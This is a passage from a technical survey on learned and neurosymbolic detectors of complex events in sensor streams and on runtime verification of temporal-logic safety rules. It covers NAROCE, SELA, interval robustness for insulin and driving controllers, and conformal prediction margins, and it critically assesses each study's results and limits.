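Labelled sensor data take a lot of work to collect. Even 2,000 five-minute traces add up to about 166 hours of recordings. The group's next method, NAROCE (called NARCE in its first version), learns the rules from synthetic lists of activities, which take almost no effort to produce. It needs sensor data only to connect the learned rules to the sensors.

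1. The language model GPT-4o writes ten simulator programs for each complex event. The programs generate 40,000 lists such as "walk, walk, flush toilet, wash", and finite-state machines label them. A Mamba network, the reasoner, learns to reproduce the labels.
2. The group freezes the reasoner and places a smaller Mamba network, the adapter, between it and the sensor encoder. Using labelled sensor traces, the adapter learns to turn sensor embeddings into the internal representation that the reasoner knows from the activity lists.
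3. The reasoner and the adapter train together for ten more rounds.

NAROCE keeps the learned imitation of the rule engine after training, whereas Neuroplex puts the original engine back. The sensor traces are labeled only for complex events, but the encoder was first trained on short clips with activity labels.

In the main test, the detector reads two-second windows of data assembled from 2.5-second clips, so one window can contain parts of two activities. The test data come only from people who were not in the training set. The table shows F1 scores.

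| Detector | Labelled sensor traces | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAROCE | 2,000 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Mamba | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| NAROCE | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Mamba | 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| LSTM | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Transformer | 10,000 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Learning the rules in advance helps most when labelled sensor data are scarce. With 2,000 traces, NAROCE came close to a Mamba model trained on 10,000. With the full 10,000, the LSTM matched NAROCE on five-minute traces, and NAROCE had a small lead on longer ones. In a test with 4,000 traces, skipping the rule learning lowered the five-minute score from 0.76 to 0.67. NAROCE needs about 1.5 times as much computation as Mamba alone but a fifteenth as much as the LSTM.

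### Tests under noise and shift

When the group shifted the windows relative to the activities or blended neighbouring windows, NAROCE with 2,000 training traces still outperformed the other detectors with 10,000, especially on long traces. The accuracy of the classifier with state machines fell sharply. However, blending in only 10% to 30% of the previous window helped most models because it smoothed out brief errors.

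To test how NAROCE handles a change in daily routines, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new simulators. NAROCE's five-minute score fell from 0.79 to 0.72 without further training. Retraining on 2,000 of the new traces raised it to 0.77.

Another test fed activity lists straight to the reasoner, without sensors, and replaced some activities with random wrong ones.

| Wrong activities | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
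|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The reasoner is therefore also sensitive to misread activities, though random errors lower its score more than real ones do. On the output of the group's trained classifier, which was wrong 5% of the time, the reasoner scored 0.78 on five-minute traces and the state machines scored 0.68. The reasoner may have learned which sequences of activities are plausible and so partly discounted isolated errors. Its advantage almost disappeared on 30-minute traces, where it scored 0.47 and the state machines scored 0.46.

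All these traces came from simulators that joined short real clips. NAROCE has not yet faced a continuous recording of someone's day.

### What a learned reasoner gives up

If the detected activities are correct, a finite-state machine's alerts are also correct, on a trace of any length. An engineer can check this by reading the machine, and can change the required washing time from 20 to 30 seconds by editing one number. A learned reasoner only approximates the rule and needs more training when the rule changes. With error-free activities, NAROCE's reasoner scored 0.76 on 30-minute traces, where the state machines would score 1.00.

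Mamba's state formula suggests how such errors can arise. Suppose training sets "keep" to 0.99 during a walk instead of exactly 1. With five-second windows, 55% of the memory of the restroom visit remains after five minutes, which may be enough for the model to get every training example right. After 30 minutes, less than 3% remains. Training on five-minute examples may therefore do little to move "keep" closer to 1, and good results on those examples do not show that it is exactly 1.

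The value of the state machine's guarantee still depends on the classifier's accuracy. On 15-minute traces, the state machines would score 1.00 to the reasoner's 0.89 if every activity were classified correctly, but with the trained classifier's errors they scored 0.53 to the reasoner's 0.59.

### A harder test of temporal rules

A neurosymbolic system does not always do well even when the rule is known. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from three common types of safety rule in linear temporal logic. Each sequence has 10 to 25 steps, and each step shows three images of street sounds, which stand in for the states of devices. The letters p, q, r and s in the table denote relations between the three sounds, such as "all different". The system must decide whether the whole sequence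 obeys the rule, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Rule | Neurosymbolic | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| After r, p never occurs | 63% | 50% |
| After every p, s eventually occurs | 71% | 59% |
| Between q and r, s follows every p | 52% | 50% |

The neurosymbolic system was given both the relations and the temporal formula and was trained with labels for every stage, but it still did little better than guessing on the hardest rule. Both systems recognised only about 80% of the images, so they read all three images in a step correctly only about half the time. Lorello and colleagues mainly blame overfitting in the stage that tracks progress through the formula. The results are preliminary, since they come from 800 training sequences and at most seven rounds of training, but they show that a correct formula can fail to help when the rest of the system trains poorly.

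### Language models as event detectors

A language model could remove the need for both the programming and the training, because a user can describe the event in plain words. Han and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a simplified task, with three events and the true activities as input. The model had to return one label for each of the 60 windows. The table shows the results with three solved examples in the prompt.

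| Model | Answers with 60 labels | F1 for the event type | F1 for the exact window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 44% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| o1-mini | 25% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 0.19 | 0 |

The last column covers only answers of the right length. The better models usually recognised what had happened but not when. The format caused part of the difficulty, since the models often returned between 55 and 65 labels. Asking only for the time of each alert would have avoided this. The group left out the larger models o1 and o3 because of their cost and delay.

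These models are now old. Wang, Zheng and Zhang (June 2026) ran a related test in *Can Large Language Models Reason about Event-Time Stream-Processing Semantics?* The model must act as a stream processor that groups events by when they happened, even if they arrive out of order. Suppose the processor adds up values in ten-second windows, and events timestamped 0, 12 and 3 seconds arrive in that order. The event at 12 closes the first window, so the processor must discard the event at 3 as late.

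Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a completely correct answer in 85% of 600 cases, and in 74% of the hardest ones. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o reached only 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41%. No stream had more than eight events. When the models could group events by order of arrival, with no late events, Sonnet's output was essentially perfect, so the windows and the arithmetic did not cause its errors.

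Both tests required the model to keep track of events itself. A model that wrote and ran a finite-state machine could avoid most of these errors. There seems to be no published test of event detection with the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Other researchers use language models only to recognise atomic events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that language models judged temporal patterns less accurately as the distance between events and the number of rules increased. Using a small model to label the events and temporal logic to check the pattern matched or beat using frontier models to judge the whole record. *VectraFlow* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for streams of clinical documents.

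### KITE and SELA

*Grammar of the Wave* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the KITE benchmark, which replaces simulated routines with 148 real recordings, 62 from pressure tests in North Sea wells and 86 from weather stations. Two engineers, each with over 20 years of experience, marked the events in the well data. For the weather data, annotators adjusted official records of fog, frost and extreme cold to fit written descriptions of these events. Unlike the labels in the UCLA studies, these therefore do not come from the detector's own state machine.

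A detector receives a description in ordinary language, such as "volume stays stable while pressure recovers and then levels off", and must find when the event starts and ends. The group's system, SELA, uses a language model that can read charts as two agents. The first agent receives only the description and turns it into a tree of simple patterns joined by four operators: "followed by", "at the same time as", "within" and "or". The second uses charts of the data to choose an interval for each pattern and rate how well the pattern fits, from 0 to 1.

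A program then combines the ratings. If patterns A and B have ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, "A followed by B" scores 0.72, the product of the two. The score is zero if the order is wrong, the gap is too long, or the two patterns use the same sensor channel at the same time.

The table shows F1 scores. In the well data, a detection counts if the overlap between the predicted and true intervals is at least 50% or 90% of the total time they cover. The weather score gives partial credit for overlap. The "best other method" and "best trained network" rows show the highest score in each column, so the entries in one row can come from different methods.

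| Method | Wells, 50% overlap | Wells, 90% overlap | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELA with GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Best other method with GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| SELA with GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Best other method with GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Best trained network | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| People using the descriptions | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The paper emphasizes SELA's lead of 13 to 14 points on the well data over a rival method that also uses charts. A simpler approach, giving GPT-5 the raw numbers and a few examples, outperformed that rival and trailed SELA by 6 to 9 points. The neural networks had very little data to train on, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they could perform with more.

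The tree mattered much more with the stronger model. When Wan and colleagues replaced it with a plain average of the ratings, the score at 50% overlap fell from 0.67 to 0.42 with GPT-5, but only from 0.44 to 0.43 with GPT-4.1. The program applies the tree exactly, but the language model estimates the intervals and ratings. Wan and colleagues therefore want experts to verify the results before anyone acts on them.

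### No detector with all three ingredients

No published complex event detector seems to enforce a physical law or an STL rule on its outputs.

SELA comes close in one respect, because it rejects any result that puts patterns in the wrong order or assigns two patterns to one channel at once. But these constraints cover only the structure of an event, not conservation laws. Its trees omit fixed durations by design, so they cannot express "within 20 seconds". *NeuroFlinkCEP* (Ntouni, Banelas and Giatrakos) connects neural detectors of simple events to written patterns and runs them across networks of devices, but it uses neither physical laws nor STL. Chevallier and colleagues combine STL with learning, but their system plans paths rather than detecting events. The insulin pump networks predict hazards and train with STL rules, but only as soft constraints.

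One obstacle is that a conservation law applies to quantities, while an event detector outputs labels. A designer could work around this by forecasting the quantities, correcting the forecast to obey the law, and then evaluating an STL formula on the result to decide whether to report an event. Methods for each step exist, but it is unclear how often the correction would remove signs of the events that the formula is meant to find. It would do so for a crash between two traffic stations, for example.

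## Checking uncertain predictions while the system runs

A monitor that evaluates an STL rule on a single forecast doesn't account for how reliable that forecast is. If a network forecasts a glucose level of 72 mg/dL and the rule is to stay above 70, the robustness is +2 and the monitor reports no problem, even when the network is often wrong by 10. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore evaluate the rule on a range of possible values. They tested this on insulin dosing and driving, where much of the uncertainty comes from what people do next.

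### Robustness as an interval

The forecaster is an LSTM that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead in three-minute steps. Dong and colleagues run it 30 times on the same input, using dropout to change its connections randomly each time. They fit a normal distribution to the 30 forecasts at each step to get a 95% range, and the ranges together form a band.

STL with uncertainty (STL-U), which Meiyi Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, evaluates a rule on the whole band. The first version reported only whether all, some or none of the traces in the band obey the rule. Dong and colleagues calculate an interval of robustness values, from the worst case to the best. "Always" takes the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends. "Eventually" does the same with maximums, and "not" reverses the signs and swaps the ends. The table applies the rule "always above 70" to four of the ten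 steps.

| Minutes ahead | 9 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band (mg/dL) | 82–90 | 72–86 | 60–80 | 40–65 |
| Robustness at this step | 12 to 20 | 2 to 16 | −10 to 10 | −30 to −5 |
| Rule up to this step | obeyed | obeyed | undecided | broken |

At 21 minutes the interval includes zero, because some values in the band obey the rule and others break it. The monitor should then report a possible violation, with both ends of the interval, rather than "safe" or "unsafe". The worst case alone can justify a small, reversible precaution, while a drastic step might wait until the upper end is also negative. Dong and colleagues' controller acts on the worst case, and cuts the background insulin by a fifth when that value is −10.

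A monitor can also produce an interval because some readings have not arrived yet. *mstlo* (2026), a tool for checking STL rules on live data, calculates an interval that narrows with each new sample and becomes a single number once the rule's time window has passed. An STL-U interval instead depends on how uncertain the forecast is.

The interval can be wider than necessary. For the band of 60–80, "above 70" and "not above 70" both score −10 to 10, and so does "above 70 or not above 70", although that statement is always true. A more serious problem is that the 95% applies to each step separately. If every range were correct and the ten steps were independent, the whole trace would stay inside the band only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The ranges may also be incorrect, because they measure how much the network's forecasts vary, and a network can be consistently wrong.

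### Choosing the width of the band

The width depends on the type and rate of dropout. Choosing the setting whose band most often contains the true trace favours very wide bands, which rarely settle whether a rule holds. Dong and colleagues instead choose the setting with the lowest

loss = −β × r + (1 − β) × d

- d is the total distance by which the true trace lies outside the band.
- r is the lower end of the robustness interval if the true trace obeyed the rule, and minus the upper end if it broke the rule. It is large when the whole band lies on the correct side of the limit.
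- β sets the balance between the two, and was 0.5 in the glucose experiments.

Suppose the true glucose level at a single step is 76 and the limit is 70.

| Band | r | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 72–80 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 76–84 | 6 | 0 | −3 |

The loss is lower for 72–80 than for 60–80 because the narrower band settles the question correctly. It is lower still for 76–84, even though the true value is at the very edge of that band, because the loss falls when the band gives a larger margin than the real one. This does limited harm, since the loss only selects a dropout setting on validation data and does not train the network's weights. Selecting the setting this way also doesn't make the band a true 95% band, and Dong and colleagues do not report how often the true trace stayed inside it.

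The choice of setting still made a large difference. Choosing it with the new loss, rather than by how often the band contained the true trace, raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.93 for simulated adults, from 0.38 to 0.71 for adolescents and from 0.68 to 0.90 for children. This score rises when the monitor correctly confirms that the rule holds and falls when it misses a hazard or raises a false alarm. Correct alarms do not count towards it.

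### Adapting insulin and braking

The insulin controller starts from a standard dosing program and changes its background dose according to the worst case in the band.

| Lowest or highest predicted glucose | Background insulin |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | stopped |
| 50 to 70 | 80% |
| 180 to 250 | 120% |
| Above 250 | 150% |

The check for low glucose comes first, so a very wide band leads to less insulin. The controller can also give the insulin for a meal up to 45 minutes early, unless current or predicted glucose is low. The printed pseudocode appears to reverse this condition, and a controller that followed it would give early insulin exactly when glucose is low.

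Dong and colleagues tested the monitor and the controller on 30 virtual patients in the UVA-Padova simulator. The first two rows of the table compare a monitor that uses only the middle of the band with one that uses the interval. The last two rows compare the standard controller with the adapted one over seven days.

| | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before a hazard (minutes) | 1.2 → 23.0 | 9.2 → 23.1 | 10.6 → 18.7 |
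| Monitor's F1 score | 0.54 → 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 90.9% → 96.3% | 80.9% → 85.2% | 63.6% → 74.8% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.8% → 2.4% | 4.2% → 3.3% | 29.4% → 19.3% |

Part of the large gain in warning time is automatic, because the edge of a band reaches a limit before its middle does. An ordinary monitor with a stricter limit, such as 80 instead of 70, would also warn earlier, but the study does not include one. Time in range rose significantly in all three groups. The number of hazards fell significantly only for adults, and the simulated children still spent almost a fifth of their time below 70. Some of the improvement may come from giving meal insulin earlier, since the experiment changed that and the background dose together.

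The second case study simulated one car following another. The rule required acceleration to stay between −6 and 6 m/s², to avoid hard braking and sharp acceleration, and the LSTM predicted two seconds ahead. For a cautious driving style, the average warning time rose from 0.13 to 1.70 seconds, and the average number of violations fell from 4.88 to 0.51. For an aggressive style, the warning time rose from 0.45 to 1.50 seconds, and violations fell from 4.18 to 0.52. The distance to the car in front grew from 14.5 to 20.0 m for the cautious style and from 12.6 to 20.3 m for the aggressive style, and speeds were slightly lower.

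The adapted controller also caps the brake and throttle at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the monitor predicts no violation. The cap alone may have prevented many of the hard stops, but it would prevent full braking in an emergency. The rule has no condition about the car in front, so a driver could obey it and still cause a collision.

### Conformal prediction

Measuring how wrong past forecasts were is a more reliable way to set the margin. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any forecaster. Suppose the designer has 99 recorded runs that the network did not see in training, and wants a 95% guarantee.

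1. For each run, a program makes a forecast at a fixed moment and subtracts the robustness the run really had from the predicted robustness. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
2. It sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose this error is 0.4.
3. In use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted robustness is below 0.4.

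If a new run resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. For the water tank, that recorded error is 0.4. A forecast that peaks at 4.7 m has a robustness of only 0.3 on the rule "always below 5 m", so the monitor raises an alarm. A forecast that peaks at 4.5 m has a robustness of 0.5, so the true robustness is at least 0.1 unless the run is among the 5% with a larger error.

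The guarantee holds even with a poor forecaster, but larger errors lead to a larger margin and more alarms. The designer needs at least 19 runs for a 95% guarantee, because with 18 the formula requires the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the error stayed within the calculated margin in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor cleared obeyed the rule. They also tested it in a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay near the centre of its lane. With 200 calibration runs, the error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs. With one of the two steering programs, the monitor cleared one run that then broke the rule.

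Their second method calculates a margin for each future value and then finds the worst case for the rule, much as STL-U does. This shows which part of the rule is at risk. The method also makes the 95% guarantee apply to the whole trace by dividing the permitted 5% failure rate among all the steps. With 200 steps, the margin at each step may fail only 0.025% of the time, and the designer needs at least 3,999 calibration runs.

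The 95% is a share of all runs, not of the runs that the monitor clears. If the monitor clears only 100 runs out of 1,000, up to 50 of those 100 can still break the rule under the guarantee. If hazards occur in only 3% of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the guarantee, because it misses a hazard in only 3% of runs. The guarantee covers a single check, so a monitor that checks every minute has many chances to be wrong. It also doesn't limit false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) monitors robots and instead calibrates its alarm threshold on successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm, but not the number of missed failures.

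### When new runs are different

Everything above assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. A margin measured in a simulator may be too small for the real machine.

One remedy is to assume a limit on the difference between calibration and use. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for STL monitors, and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to groups of drones. Suppose no outcome's probability differs by more than three percentage points between calibration and use. The designer then aims for 98% instead of 95%, and takes the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. If the limit is five points or more, no number of calibration runs can give a 95% guarantee under this measure of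 difference.

In one example, Zhao and colleagues used flight data with more noise in the test runs than in the calibration runs. Only the corrected version reached the 80% target. They had estimated the size of the shift from data, but they acknowledge that designers often do not know it exactly. The method therefore replaces the assumption of no shift with an assumption about how large the shift can be.

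Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, instead give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the runs seen in deployment. This needs some data from the new setting, and the guarantee depends on how well the weights are estimated.

An average can also hide a bad result for a rare situation. If 90 of 100 days are dry and 10 are stormy, a monitor whose margin holds on every dry day but only half the stormy ones still reaches 95%. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in classification by calibrating each class separately. The method guarantees that the true class is among those the system lists, but not that the trace obeys the rule for that class. Separate calibration also needs enough runs of each kind, which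 are hard to collect for storms.

### Reporting "unknown" when a sensor fails

Conformal prediction does not specify how a monitor should respond when a sensor stops sending data. An ordinary recurrent network still produces a verdict, and a missing input can silently change it from "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recurrent monitor that uses three truth values: true, false and unknown.

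In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, "false and unknown" is false, because one false part makes an "and" false, while "true and unknown" is unknown. For example, a rule might require a tank's level to be below 5 m and its pump to be running. If the level gauge fails, the verdict is unknown while the pump runs, but false if the pump has stopped. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) uses the third value for incomplete traces, when the readings so far do not settle a rule.

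During training, each neuron in Damera and colleagues' network is a smooth polynomial with two inputs. Afterwards, a program replaces each neuron with a logic gate, a fixed table that gives the output for each of the nine combinations of true, false and unknown inputs. In 197 of the 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates, changing an input to "unknown" can make the output unknown but can never flip it between true and false. If a network contains only these gates, losing a sensor cannot flip the verdict at that step.

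The finished networks do not fully meet this condition. Memory built only from such gates tends to drift towards "unknown" and lose stored information, so Damera and colleagues first choose gates that keep the memory stable. They then swap in gates with both properties wherever this barely reduces accuracy. Between 76% and 86% of the gates in the final networks qualified, so the proof does not cover any of those networks as a whole.

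They tested six rules, such as "keep heading towards the goal until you reach it", on 816 simulated paths through a maze. The rules concern the next few steps, so the monitor has to predict as well as check. They trained one version on verdicts calculated from exact measurements, and the other on verdicts calculated after rounding each measurement to true, false or unknown. Rounding produced more "unknown" verdicts to learn from. The table shows averages over the six rules.

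| | Exact check of past data | Ordinary recurrent network | Three values, exact labels | Three values, rounded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 38.2% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 64.0% |
| Verdict not flipped when one input is lost | – | 91.3% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| No flips across all combinations of lost inputs | – | – | 85.4% | 93.0% |

The logic gates alone brought almost no benefit, since the verdicts of the version with exact labels stayed the same about as often as those of the ordinary network. The version with rounded labels was more stable but less accurate. On one rule, it never flipped a verdict, and it output "unknown" when all inputs were lost, while the other two networks never output "unknown".

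Reporting "unknown" also depends on detecting that input is missing. A traffic detector that counts 80 vehicles instead of 100 still delivers a number, and the monitor will treat it as known. In their October 2026 agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want each component to report "unknown" or a degraded status when data are missing, and also when its uncertainty is too high or its operating assumptions fail.

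### A lawful prediction and a safe outcome

A correction step that keeps every forecast of the tank level below 5 m is a hard constraint on the forecast, but it doesn't limit the water itself. It has no exceptions and needs no calibration runs. Conformal prediction compares forecasts with what actually happened, so its 95% statistical guarantee applies to the true level. That guarantee allows exceptions and depends on new runs resembling old ones.

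Combining the two can expose a badly chosen constraint. Suppose the tank overflows by half a metre in 10 of 99 calibration runs. The constrained forecast peaks at 5 m at most in those runs, so its robustness is at least 0, while the true robustness is −0.5. The 95th smallest error is then at least 0.5, and the monitor raises an alarm for every forecast that peaks above 4.5 m. The calibration shows that the forecasts are too optimistic, but it cannot restore the information that the constraint removed. A forecast peak of 5 m may mean that the tank will be full or that it will overflow, and the monitor cannot tell the two cases apart. The same would happen with a layer like PAL, which gives forbidden positions a probability of zero.

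Zheng and colleagues warn against merging different kinds of evidence into a single confidence score. A proof about a component, a calibrated threshold and a record of test failures hold under different assumptions, and a designer who averages them can no longer tell which assumption has failed. Zheng and colleagues count thresholds calibrated through testing as empirical evidence rather than formal guarantees, and point out that a change in conditions can invalidate such a threshold before anything unsafe happens.

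A correct alarm is useful only if something acts on it in time. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override triggers when the worst case within the conformal margins breaks the rule. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from the learned controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. The insulin and driving controllers of Dong and colleagues have no verified fallback. They adjust the dose or the brake by fixed rules, and the evidence that these adjustments help comes only from simulation.

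Acting on alarms also changes the system that the monitor was calibrated on. If nobody intervened during the calibration runs, the forecast errors were measured on a tank whose valve stayed as it was or a patient whose dose did not change. The forecast and its margin may no longer apply once the override takes over, just as glucose forecasts failed when a controller began to choose the doses. The designer would have to collect new calibration runs with the override in place, and again after every change to it.
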